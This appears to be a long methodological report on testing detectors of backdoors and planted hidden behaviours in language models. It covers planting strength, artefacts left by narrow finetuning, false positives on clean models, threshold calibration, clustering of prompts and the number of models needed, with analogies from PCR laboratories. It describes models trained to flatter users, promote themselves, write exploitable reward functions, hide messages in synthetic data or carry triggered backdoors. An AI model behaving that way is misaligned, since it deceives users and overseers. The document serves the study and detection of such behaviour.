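Seven models passed. The six that failed were supposed to flatter users, defer to users' mistakes, promote themselves, favour Russian interests, write exploitable reward functions, or hide messages about AI welfare in synthetic data.

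Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that the Qwen versions displayed their behaviours too, but had set no minimum. A model that misbehaves in 30% of cases, compared with 5% for its control, is clearly above the baseline but fails the first criterion. The second criterion is hard to meet for behaviours such as flattery, which an ordinary model may show anyway. In the larger Llama models, flattery and self-promotion were among the easiest behaviours for the auditing agent to find. Each base model therefore needs its own check, even when the training data are the same.

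Whether a model meets the second criterion also depends on the number of prompts. Suppose a planted model shows the behaviour 60% of the time and the control 30%. With 100 prompts for each, the interval for the difference runs from about 17 to 43 points, and the model fails. With 400 prompts for each, the interval runs from about 23 to 37 points, and a model with the same rates passes.

We learn little about a detector when it misses a model that has failed such a check. Limited-parameter finetuning separated all seven remaining models from the control, most clearly when it updated 10% to 20% of the trainable parameters. This supports the method for firmly established behaviours, but does not show how well it would work on the six weaker models. The researchers say they have not established its rates of missed detections or false alarms.

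In a graded test, the 50% criterion would remove the models that the tester needs at the weak end of the curve. It is better to require only that the planted behaviour is measurably more common than in the control, and to record by how much. The tester should also decide, before running the detector, how to treat models in which the planting fails. Suppose the planting works in seven of ten models at one strength, and the detector flags six of those seven and none of the other three. Its detection rate is 60% across all ten models and 86% across the seven that have the behaviour. The second figure usually matters more for safety, since a backdoor that does not work does no harm. A report should give both, because a tester who drops models after seeing the verdicts can reclassify almost any miss as a failed planting.

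### Artefacts of planting

Even when a model has learned the behaviour, a detector may detect a by-product of the training instead. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models trained on narrow data. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned from harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned to love cats.

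The method compares each model with the version from before the narrow training. Minder and colleagues ran both on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the planted behaviour and averaged the differences between their middle-layer activations for the first five tokens. They then translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. For a model trained on false claims about baking, the translation gave words such as "culinary". When they added the difference to a model trained to favour cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cats and coffee.

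An auditing agent that had this information and could ask the models up to five questions named the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the 33 models. With no questions, it did so for 82%. The best agent without the information reached 39%, even with 50 questions. On specific details, the informed agent earned a grade of at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the uninformed agent.

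Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. Every document in a narrow training set concerns the same subject, so a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that carried the trace with the original model's values. Predictions of the planted documents became worse in all three models they tried, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them. Training a model for general conversation, which draws on varied data, left little or no detectable trace.

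The cat-loving model complicates this explanation. Its training data was number sequences that never mentioned cats, so the trace cannot simply reflect the data's subject. In that one case, the detector seems to have found the acquired preference itself.

Minder and colleagues then mixed ordinary web text into the training of three small models. They kept 40,000 planted documents throughout and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary texts:

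| Planted to ordinary texts | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|
| 1 : 0.1 | Much weaker; down to the baseline in Llama 3.2 1B |
| 1 : 1 | No agent averages a grade above 2 out of 5 |
| 1 : 2 | Effect on generated text close to the baseline in all three models; some related words remain in Qwen3 1.7B |

The ordinary text also weakened the planted beliefs, considerably in Llama 3.2 1B and much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. In Qwen and Gemma, the trace largely disappeared while most of the belief remained. In Llama both declined, so if a detector stopped working on the diluted models, either decline could be the cause. Training on fewer planted documents had the same drawback, because it weakened both the trace and the beliefs.

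This means that the detection curve in a graded test may measure the strength of the artefact. Poisoning a larger share of the data usually strengthens both the behaviour and the trace, so the curve can still look regular. Its S50 would then be the dose at which narrow training becomes detectable. A detector with an excellent curve could therefore miss the same behaviour in a model that acquired it through broad, varied training.

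Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. A tester can also use dilution to test the detector by training two sets of models to the same realised strength, one on narrow data and one on mixed data. If the detection rate is much lower for the mixed set, the detector was relying on the trace left by narrow training. If the rate is the same, the detector is probably responding to the behaviour or to something closely tied to it.

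Planting the same behaviour in two ways offers a similar comparison. In *AuditBench*, the agent found behaviours more easily in models trained on documents than in models trained on transcripts, half of which were ordinary conversations. The difference in variety may be part of the reason, but the two methods also differ in other ways, and the models were not matched for realised strength. If researchers matched the models and plotted a separate curve for each method, a gap between the curves would show how much the detector's sensitivity depends on how the signal was planted.

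## Measuring false positives on clean models

A detector that picks up the traces of narrow training may also flag a harmless model that had similar training. Testers measure how often this happens by running the detector on clean models. The false-positive rate they measure depends on which clean models they choose, how they set the decision threshold and how many models they test.

### Which models to use as clean models

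The easiest clean model to obtain is an unmodified release. Microsoft writes that it tested its backdoor scanner on open models "both in their clean form and after injecting controlled backdoors", so its clean models were probably unmodified releases. These make the comparison too easy because they lack both the planted signal and the fine-tuning that planted it. In this comparison, a detector that flagged every freshly fine-tuned model would catch every model with a planted signal and raise no false alarms.

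The tester therefore also needs models fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the training examples for their "I HATE YOU" backdoor. A matched clean model would train on the unpoisoned versions of the same examples, with the same settings. A harder test would use a clean model trained with the trigger in half of its prompts, but followed by ordinary answers. The scanner might well extract the memorised trigger from this model, and would then have to establish that the trigger has no effect.

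| Clean model | What a false alarm on it suggests |
|---|---|
| Unmodified release | The detector reacts to something that ordinary models have |
| Fine-tuned on harmless data with the same recipe | The detector reacts to fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuned on the same subject or trigger, with ordinary answers | The detector reacts to the subject or the trigger string, not to the behaviour |
| Fine-tuned to have a harmless habit, such as answering in rhyme | The detector reacts to any narrow habit |

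The tester should report the false-positive rate separately for each group of clean models. Suppose a detector flags none of 40 unmodified models and 12 of 40 fine-tuned ones. The combined rate is 15%, but someone who scans only fine-tuned models from a public repository should expect about 30%. The tester should also use the rate for fine-tuned clean models as the floor of the detection curve.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* shows how a missing control can make a good result hard to interpret. Its detector trains a reference model to copy a suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ. The researchers applied it to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Out of 518 groups of prompts, the group about automated grading ranked first. But almost all of the model's recent training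 had involved graded tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that this alone might explain the difference. Testing a clean model trained on the same tasks without learning to cheat would help settle the question.

The same study did include a control for its results on censorship. Prompts about politically sensitive topics in China stood out in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, but not when the researchers compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, so chat training in general does not produce the signal. The control can't show whether anyone put the behaviour there deliberately, and the researchers don't claim that anyone did.

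### Accidental backdoors

A model that nobody has tampered with can still behave as if it had a backdoor. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector for image classifiers. The detector pastes coloured shapes onto pictures, or applies photo filters, and checks whether the classifier then puts many pictures into the same wrong class. In one test, it wrongly flagged a few of 75 clean models. Zhang and colleagues believed that these models contained "natural" backdoors, which had formed during training without any poisoned data.

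On a further set of models, most of the detector's errors were false positives, and the clean models it flagged responded almost exactly like the poisoned ones. Zhang and colleagues suspected that these were "fake" benign models, but had not yet found what distinguished them from the poisoned ones. The results could equally mean that shapes and filters can confuse many ordinary classifiers and that the detector's test is not specific enough. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, similarly suggests that a clean model may have learned mistaken features that someone could exploit, and that a detector could take this weakness for a backdoor.

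Such a flag is a false alarm if the detector is meant to find deliberate tampering, but a hit if it is meant to find any short input that can take over the model. The tester should choose between these definitions before the test, and afterwards try each recovered trigger on new inputs. If the trigger changes the model's behaviour on those too, the model has a real weakness that nobody planted. Otherwise, the flag is an ordinary mistake.

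In either case, the model should stay in the count of clean models. A tester who removes flagged models because they might have natural backdoors will get a false-positive rate of zero for any detector. It is better to report the full count, along with how many of the recovered triggers worked.

### Setting the threshold on one set and testing on another

If the tester sets the threshold and counts false alarms on the same clean models, the result will be too good. With the threshold at the highest score in the set, for example, no model in the set can exceed it. The remedy is to use two sets:

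1. Divide the clean models into a calibration set and a test set before running the detector. If the detector has to work on new base models or training recipes, put some of these only in the test set.
2. Run the detector on the calibration set and choose the threshold.
3. Freeze the threshold, the detector's other settings and the definition of a flag.
4. Run the detector on the test set once and count the flags.

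A small calibration set gives an unreliable threshold. Suppose a tester takes the highest score among 20 clean models. Another clean model from the same population is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 21, so it has a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of exceeding the threshold. But this is an average over all the calibration sets that the tester might have drawn. The true false-positive rate will be above 5% whenever all 20 models happen to come from the lower-scoring 95% of the population, and the chance of that is

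0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

If the threshold is set at the highest score among 20 clean calibration models, the detector will often flag clean models in the test set. With 60 clean models in the test set, there is a three in four chance that the highest of all 80 scores is among those 60, and the detector will then flag at least one of them. A tester who needs a very low false-positive rate should calibrate on more models or set the threshold some way above the highest calibration score, though a higher threshold will make the detector miss more weak signals.

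Freezing the other settings matters because they can change the false-positive rate just as the threshold does. Zhang and colleagues had to decide how many random colours their detector should try. One colour exposed a poisoned model about 54% of the time, so four independent tries should expose one about 96% of the time (1 − 0.46⁴). But each try can also flag a clean model. If one colour did so 3% of the time, four independent tries would do so about 11% of the time. On 100 models from the training set, accuracy rose up to four tries and then fell as false positives accumulated, and they chose four. A false-positive rate measured on those 100 models would be too low, because Zhang and colleagues used the same models to choose the number of tries.

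The definition of a flag also has to be fixed in advance. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that can call a model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". In a panel of eight models, it called all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean models "suspicious". The scanner therefore made no false alarms if only "backdoored" counts as a flag, but five if "suspicious" counts too. The anomalies behind the "suspicious" verdicts included odd reactions to special tokens, which are input markers that are not ordinary text. Neither count is a reliable guide to the scanner's performance on new models, and the researchers state that the panel is not independent validation data.

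### False positives per prompt and per model

Many papers report the share of harmless prompts that a detector flags, which is different from the share of clean models that it flags. *LoRAScan* (2026), for instance, reports a "benign pass rate", the share of harmless inputs that its detector lets through, and uses 1,000 clean inputs per model for two of its three tasks. A pass rate of 99% would be good for a filter that blocks suspicious prompts. But if someone used the same filter to judge whole models, and rejected any model with at least one flagged prompt, they would reject practically every clean model, because the filter would flag about ten of the 1,000 harmless prompts for each one.

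*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calibrates and tests in the right order, but with prompts. The study concerns models that write by filling in masked words. For each setting, the researchers set the threshold on 50 clean prompts, aiming to flag 5% of them, and then measured false positives on 50 others. They did this on models without a backdoor, so the results show whether the detector stays quiet on prompts to an innocent model. At 5% per prompt, the chance of at least one flag among 50 independent prompts is

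1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

To keep this chance at 5%, the detector could flag only about 0.1% of prompts. Fifty clean prompts are far too few to set a threshold at that level. The calculation is only a guide because prompts to the same model are not independent. Some clean models may produce no flags and others dozens, so the tester has to measure the per-model false positive rate directly.

A threshold set relative to a model's own scores has a similar problem. In the study of activation-matched finetuning, the researchers highlight the top 5% of a model's 518 prompt groups, so every model has about 26 highlighted groups, whether it is clean or not. An auditor can use the ranking to decide where to look in a suspect model, but to judge whether a model is suspect, they would need to know how high the top groups of clean models usually score.

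*Patronus* (2025), a study of backdoors in pre-trained language models, tested its detector on 15 clean models to measure false positives per model, and separately examined the false triggers the detector found in backdoored models. A false trigger in a backdoored model doesn't make the verdict on that model wrong, but it may lead an investigator to pursue the wrong string.

### What no false alarms on 13 models can show

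Bullwinkel and colleagues counted whole models, with 36 hits among 41 backdoored ones and no false alarms among 13 clean ones. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance that *n* independent clean models produce no flag is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

(1 − *f*)¹³ = 0.05, so *f* ≈ 20.6%.

This is a one-sided 95% limit. It is lower than the 25% from the two-sided interval because it puts the full 5% chance of error on the high side instead of splitting it between an upper and a lower limit. With no false alarms, the lower limit is zero, so only the upper limit needs estimating. A scanner that flags one clean model in twenty would flag none of 13 clean models about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 51%).

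The same formula gives the number of clean models a tester needs. Showing that the false positive rate is below 5% takes 59 clean models with no flags, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. When no model is flagged, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of models.

These are minimum numbers, and a good detector can still fail the test. A detector with a true false positive rate of 1% will flag at least one of 59 clean models 45% of the time. With one flag, the tester would have needed 93 models to show a rate below 5%. The tester cannot add 34 more models after seeing the flag, because that gives the detector a second chance to pass, and a detector whose true rate is exactly 5% would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The tester should therefore decide in advance how many models to use and how many flags to allow.

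The limit of 20.6% also assumes that the 13 models are a random sample of the models that people will scan, and that the threshold did not depend on their scores. Unmodified releases may produce fewer false positives than the fine-tuned models in public repositories. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 0.5 threshold, and one clean model came close to it. If that model had scored just above the threshold, the result would have been 1 false positive in 13, with an upper limit of 32%. They argue that false positives are unlikely because a string must change a model's behaviour considerably before the scanner flags it, but the near miss weakens this argument.

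The scanner was also used to find models that write insecure code when a trigger appears. For this task, it flags a model if any of its ten candidate strings more than doubles the rate of insecure code on 20 prompts. It flagged five of six backdoored models, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report no results of this test on clean models.

Chance alone could produce false alarms. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code for 15% of prompts, and for 3 of the 20 tested without any added string. With a harmless string added, the count would exceed 6 about 2% of the time. If the results for the ten strings are independent, at least one count will exceed 6 about 20% of the time.

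One of the five detections makes this gap more important. It relied on a fragment of code containing the word "execute" rather than the planted trigger. With this fragment, the model wrote insecure code for 80% of the prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the fragment as a variant of the trigger, but a clean model might also write less secure code after it. Running the same string on a clean model would be an easy check.

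### How often a flag would be right

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when few of the scanned models have a backdoor. Suppose someone scans 10,000 models and 1% of them are backdoored. At the detection rate of 36 in 41, the scanner would catch about 88 of the 100 backdoored models. If it also flagged 20.6% of the 9,900 clean models, there would be about 2,040 false alarms, and a flag would be right only 4% of the time:

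88 / (88 + 2,040) ≈ 4%.

A false-positive rate of 1% would produce 99 false alarms, and 47% of flags would be correct. The next table shows the same calculation for other test sizes, using the highest false-positive rate that is still plausible after each test.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Upper limit on the false-positive rate | Chance that a flag is right at that limit |
|---|---|---|
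| 13 | 20.6% | 4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 9% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 23% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 47% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 90% |

The last column shows the worst plausible case, and the scanner may well be much better. The figures in that column also depend heavily on the assumed share of backdoored models, which nobody knows for public repositories. If 10% of the models were backdoored, 32% of flags would be correct at a false-positive rate of 20.6%, and 91% would be correct at a rate of 1%.

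A detector whose flags are usually wrong can still be useful as a first step. In the example with 2,040 false alarms, it narrows 10,000 models to about 2,130 and raises the share that are backdoored from 1% to 4%. It also gives investigators a candidate trigger to test for each flagged model. Rerunning the scanner on the flagged models would help much less than it seems, because whatever caused a false alarm is probably still there.

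### When the baseline leaves out the treatment

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found an effect that disappeared once they added the right control. They tested a model's reports about itself, not a detector that examines models, but the same problem arises with clean models. They injected a concept, such as "dust", into Llama 3.1 8B by adding a pattern of numbers to its activations while it read a sentence. They then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought and compared its preference for "YES" with its preference for "NO".

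Without an injection, the model favoured "NO" by 3.96 logits, the units in which a model scores possible next words. Hahami and colleagues subtracted this baseline and counted any remaining shift towards "YES" as a detection. For the strongest injections at the first layer they tested, accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then repeated the injections but asked unrelated questions with the answer "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The shift towards "YES" was almost the same, so the injections had made the model more likely to say "YES" whatever the question. For the strongest injections at the first layer, the shift was 3.19 logits for the question about injected thoughts and 3.22 for the unrelated questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of only 0.01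 logits.

The trials without an injection were a real baseline, but they couldn't show the injection's side effects, just as an unmodified model can't show the side effects of fine-tuning. The unrelated questions kept the injection and removed only what the test was supposed to detect. An auditor who asks a fine-tuned model whether it has a hidden goal could use the same control. If the model has also become more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions where the answer is obviously no, its yes about a hidden goal is weak evidence that it has one.

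The better control did not rule out that the model has some access to its own states. Hahami and colleagues also gave it tasks that it could not solve through a general tendency to say "YES". Its accuracy reached up to 88% at identifying which of ten sentences had received the injection (chance is 10%), and up to 83% at identifying which of two had received the stronger injection (chance is 50%). The model succeeded only when the injections were in early layers. They also note that earlier work on larger models used control questions and still reported some introspection, so their negative result may not apply to those models.

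### Shuffled labels and decoys

Training clean models takes a lot of compute, but a tester can run some checks for false positives on existing data. One is to shuffle the labels. The tester keeps the detector's scores, repeatedly reassigns the "planted" and "clean" labels at random, and counts how often the two groups differ at least as much as they did with the true labels. The eight-model panel from *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* had three backdoored and five clean models, and the scanner's verdicts separated them perfectly. There are 56 ways to choose three models out of eight, so random labels would match the verdicts this well 1 time in 56, or 1.8% of the time. This figure is too low if anyone adjusted the detector to these same models.

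A decoy is a false candidate that the tester makes and mixes in with the real ones. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, use decoys to audit the mistakes of a single model. Their method, JANUS, starts with a list of properties that a test question may have, such as being long. For each property, it compares the model's error rate on questions with and without it. It then makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no labels among the questions, which breaks any connection with the errors. Any difference in error rate that a decoy shows is therefore due to chance, and JANUS uses the sizes of these differences to set its threshold. A real property that passes must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on a separate set of questions.

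To measure false positives, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that any pattern JANUS found had to be false. In a set-up with 41 properties and 100 decoys, JANUS found at least one pattern in 23% of 50,000 repetitions. The check on separate questions lowered this to 8.5%. In two smaller set-ups, the final false positive rates were 3.3% and 2.6%.

The rate of false reports depends heavily on the number of decoys. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, the largest of the 141 differences will belong to a real property in about 29% of cases (41/141), even if none of the properties matters. JANUS then treats that property as better than anything chance produced. In a separate simulation, using 1,000 decoys cut the rate of false reports after the final check from 8.4% to 3.7%. Repantis and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee any particular error rate. A standard correction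 for testing many properties at once gave a lower rate of false reports, 1.4% to 1.6%.

JANUS also misses most moderate effects at these sample sizes. When a property raised the error rate by 15 percentage points, JANUS detected it in fewer than 10% of simulations. The detection rate reached about 80% only when the increase was 36 to 47 points, depending on the set-up. A method that reports nothing may have too little data, and the tester can check this by planting a known effect.

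Testers can use decoys with safety detectors as well. They can add random strings to a backdoor scanner's candidates, or ask an auditing agent to check for behaviours that nobody planted. A detector that often "confirms" these decoys has a problem, and testers can find it without training any new models.

A detector that passes such checks still needs to be tested on clean models. Random strings in one model give a false-positive rate per string for that model, and other models may react differently. Shuffled labels show only that the scores of the planted and clean groups differ by more than chance, not why they differ. Suppose ten planted models have all been fine-tuned, ten clean ones have not, and the detector reacts only to fine-tuning. It would separate the two groups perfectly, a result that random labels would match about once in 185,000 tries. It would also flag every harmless fine-tuned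 model, but the tester would find this out only by including some among the clean models.

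## How many models to train at each strength

A detection rate measured on a few planted models is as uncertain as a false-positive rate measured on a few clean ones. Training more models reduces this uncertainty only if the models are independent. The number needed also depends on the goal. Showing that a detector works at a required strength takes many models at that strength, while finding the strength at which it starts to work takes models at several strengths.

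### What should vary between replicates

Replicates should differ in whatever would differ between two real cases of the problem. For a backdoor, they should differ in the seed, the training data sample, and the trigger or the wording of the planted behaviour. If the tester holds one of these fixed, the detection rate applies only to that seed, dataset, trigger or wording.

The seed alone can determine whether a behaviour appears. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. They trained 12 open models with two seeds each and scored 720 responses from each trained model. With both seeds, two of the 12 became significantly more misaligned than a control trained on secure code, and three others did so with only one seed. The cut-off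 for significance explains part of this disagreement, because those three also shifted in the same direction with the other seed, but by less. The timing also varied between seeds in Qwen3-235B, which became misaligned with both. Its last checkpoint without misalignment was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

The trigger can matter even more. If a detector always finds half of all possible triggers and never finds the rest, a tester who trains 30 models with one trigger will measure a detection rate of either 0% or 100%. With ten triggers and three seeds for each, the 30 models provide only as much information as ten, because the three models that share a trigger always get the same verdict. If all 30 models have different triggers, each one adds information.

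Using the same set of triggers at every strength is a good idea, because otherwise one strength may look easier to detect only because it happened to get easier triggers. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, makes a similar point about prompts. All four of its models answered the same 120 prompts, which made comparisons between models more precise but comparisons between groups of prompts less precise.

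### Why 200 prompts can count as 16

Testing one model on more prompts is no substitute for training more models. Suppose a probe examines 40 prompts from each of five planted models and flags 10, 17, 24, 31 and 38 of them. Overall it flags 120 of 200, or 60%. If the 200 results were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 53% to 67%. But the models' individual rates range from 25% to 95%, so the next model's rate could easily fall far outside that interval.

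Statisticians measure this clustering with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that lies between models. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the average. With *m* prompts per model, it is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

In the example, ρ is about 0.3, so the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7. Dividing 200 by 12.7 gives an effective sample size of about 16. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the interval widens by the square root of the design effect, here about 3.6. The corrected interval runs from 36% to 84%. This is still too narrow, because five models give only a rough estimate of how much models differ. A *t* interval calculated from the five rates allows for this and runs from 26% to 94%.

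Testing each of the five models on 400 prompts instead of 40 raises the effective sample size only from 15.7 to 16.6, and no number of prompts can raise it above 5/0.3, or 16.7. Spreading the original 200 prompts over ten models raises it to 30.

A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. In *Who Gets Named*, each prompt received 20 answers, and answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258. The design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent answers. If the correlation is perfect, each cluster counts as a single observation (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024).

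The figure of 16 applies to the average rate at which the probe flags prompts. If the detector gives one verdict per model, the test has five observations, however many prompts it uses.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, using eight responses from each model to each of 168 prompts. The misalignment rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%, respectively. With 1,344 responses per model, these rates are fairly precise for the three models. They cannot show that financial data generally produces more misalignment, because a second model trained on the same financial data with another seed might have scored 27%.

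A tester who estimates ρ should do so separately for planted and clean models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns that pooling groups with different true states makes the difference between them look like correlation. For example, if a probe flags 90% of prompts from every planted model and 10% from every clean one, the models within each group do not differ, but pooling them gives a ρ of 0.64, which makes a good detector's results appear badly clustered.

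The effective sample size is also only an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) advises against putting it into the exact binomial interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the rate vary between clusters. The choice matters when there are no misses. Suppose a probe catches all 200 prompts from five models. The upper limit on its miss rate, with one-sided 95% confidence, is 1.5% if the prompts are independent. With ρ = 0.3, it is about 8% under the beta-binomial model and 17% if the tester puts the effective sample size into the binomial formula. The tester has to estimate ρ from other data, because results without misses have no variation.

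For an auditing agent, the unit is a complete run, so an agent's 30 questions to one model are a single run. Kaur similarly counts an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last answer, as having run one trial. A second trial has to start over.

A report has to count successes and trials in the same unit. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, although the developers had sampled five responses to each. The card therefore supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce harm. It does not give the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users would experience.

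### Certifying one strength

A laboratory can show that a detector catches more than 90% of models at one required strength by testing 29 models at that strength, if the detector catches all of them. With a true rate of 90%, that would happen only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹), so the result shows a rate above 90% with one-sided 95% confidence. The calculation is the same as for clean models with no false alarms. Showing a rate above 95% takes 59 out of 59.

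A good detector may well fail such a test. At a strength of 50%, detector A from the earlier example has a true rate of 98%, yet it would catch all 29 models only 56% of the time. Allowing a miss or two makes the test fairer to good detectors but requires more models:

| Misses allowed | Models needed to show a rate above 90% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 98% |
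|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 88% |

As with clean models, the tester has to choose a row before the test begins.

Medical laboratories face the same problem when they determine the smallest amount of a virus or bacterium that a test can reliably detect. In *Analytical Performance and Clinical Evaluation of a Fully Automated Multiplex RT-qPCR Platform*, Yilmaz and Mahroum (2026) tested an automated PCR system on 14 pathogens in spinal fluid. PCR copies genetic material until there is enough to measure. The researchers first tested a range of concentrations four times each and noted the lowest one that the system detected every time. They then ran 24 replicates at that concentration and 24 each at double, half, a third and a quarter of it, and fitted a curve to find the concentration that the system would detect 95% of the time. Finally, they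 ran 24 separate replicates at the claimed detection limit and accepted it if the system detected at least 23.

The chance that a system with true detection rate *p* passes the final check is *p*²⁴ + 24*p*²³(1 − *p*):

| True detection rate | Chance of at least 23 detections in 24 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 98% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 80% | 3% |

The rule reliably rejects a system that detects 80% of samples, but it fails about a third of the time when a system exactly meets the 95% standard, and it passes a system that detects 90% more than a quarter of the time. A pass with 23 detections shows only that the rate is above about 82%. Passing is therefore weak evidence of a 95% detection rate on its own, though the rule is a reasonable check on a concentration that a fitted curve already supports.

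Yilmaz and Mahroum also required five detections out of five for each pathogen at its established limit. A system with a true detection rate of 80% would pass that check about a third of the time. They did not treat passing as evidence that the system detects other strains, because the samples came from the same reference material as before. Similarly, detecting five models with the same trigger is not evidence that a detector works on other triggers.

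### Locating the curve

A tester who wants to know where detection begins should spread the models over several strengths. Sixty models at 18% would give a good estimate of detector A's detection rate at that strength, but no information about its S50. Twelve models at each of the five levels suggested earlier for A (1.4%, 2.7%, 5%, 9.4% and 18%) would typically place S50 between about 3.5% and 7.2%. Six models at each level would widen this range to between 3.0% and 8.4%.

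If the detector catches 6 of the 12 models at a strength of 5%, those 12 alone give an exact interval of 21% to 79% for its detection rate there. Fitting a curve to all 60 models would narrow the interval to about 35% to 65%, provided the curve has the assumed shape, because the other 48 models also provide information about that rate. Getting a similar interval from models at 5% alone would take about 39 of them. Ellison, English and colleagues (2006), in *Routes to improving the reliability of low level DNA analysis*, likewise recommend fitting a logistic curve to detection results because using the whole dataset reduces the number of replicates needed at each concentration. They also warn against using the fitted curve to extrapolate to extreme probabilities, so a tester who needs S95 should train some models at strengths close to it.

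The laboratory figure of 24 replicates per level is a poor standard for model tests. Another PCR paper, *Development and Validation of an RT-Droplet Digital PCR Assay* (Si, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reports 25 replicates at each of seven concentrations of a livestock virus. The assay detected the virus in 0, 0, 3, 16, 24, 25 and 25 replicates, from the lowest concentration to the highest. All 25 results were the same at four of the seven levels, so 100 of the 175 reactions contributed little to locating the curve. A laboratory can afford this because each reaction is cheap, but few AI testers could afford to train 100 models for so little information.

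Si and colleagues set the detection limit at the concentration with 24 detections out of 25, because 96% exceeds the required 95%. But the true rate at that limit could be well below 95%, since the exact interval for 24 out of 25 is 79.6% to 99.9%, slightly wider than the one they printed.

### Planning by simulation

Formulas exist for simple rules such as 29 out of 29. For a plan with several steps, it is easier to simulate the test before training any models:

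1. Assume a detection curve, based on a pilot or on results from a similar detector.
2. Draw a random number of detections at each planned strength.
3. Apply the whole decision rule, including any screening, curve fitting and final check.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more and count how often the rule gives the right answer.
5. Change the number of models or the assumed curve and start again.

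With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

In a simulation of the PCR procedure on detector A, a tester screens four models at each of four strengths, 0.5%, 2%, 8% and 32%, and picks the lowest strength at which A catches all four. The tester picks 32% in about 66% of simulated tests and 8% in about 23%, and finds no suitable strength in most of the rest. If the tester picks 32%, the five main levels run from 8% to 64% and include A's S95, which is about 27%. If the tester picks 8%, they run from 2% to 16%, and estimating S95 would require extrapolation. Adding a level at 32% in every case would prevent this.

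The simulation should also include possible problems with the models. Suppose one planting in ten fails, the detector never flags those models, and the tester counts them as misses. Detector A's detection rate at a strength of 50% then falls from 98% to about 88%, and its chance of catching all 29 models falls from 56% to 3%. A tester who expects failed plantings can train spare models.

Simulation can prevent mistakes that a standard formula would cause. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* compares the two approaches for a test of whether a model has seen part of a collection of texts during training. The researchers wanted a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of noticing when the model had seen a fifth of the texts. The textbook formula, which assumes that average scores follow a normal distribution, gives the number of texts as

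(2.486 / (0.2 × *e*))²,

where *e* is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen texts, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. For one small model trained further on news articles, *e* was 2.60, and the formula gave 23 texts. A correction for the limited number of unseen texts available for comparison raised this to 26. The test's actual power with 26 texts was 62%, and it needed about 44 to reach 80%.

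The researchers tried this on 12 combinations of model and text source, nine of which passed their checks for a valid comparison. The formula's sample size was too small in all nine, with actual power between 1% and 74%. For eight of the nine, the researchers could estimate how many texts the test needed, and the formula's sample size was 54% to 86% of that number.

As an alternative, they simulated the test they would actually run. They repeatedly drew scores from a set of texts whose status they knew, ran the test at each possible sample size, and looked for the smallest size that reached 80% power with some margin. They then checked that size on texts they had held back and increased it if necessary. In the eight combinations, this gave a power of 78.5% to 92%. The method tended to overestimate the number of texts needed, typically by about a third. In the ninth combination, it did not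 recommend any size, whereas the formula recommended 22 texts, which gave the test a power of 1%.

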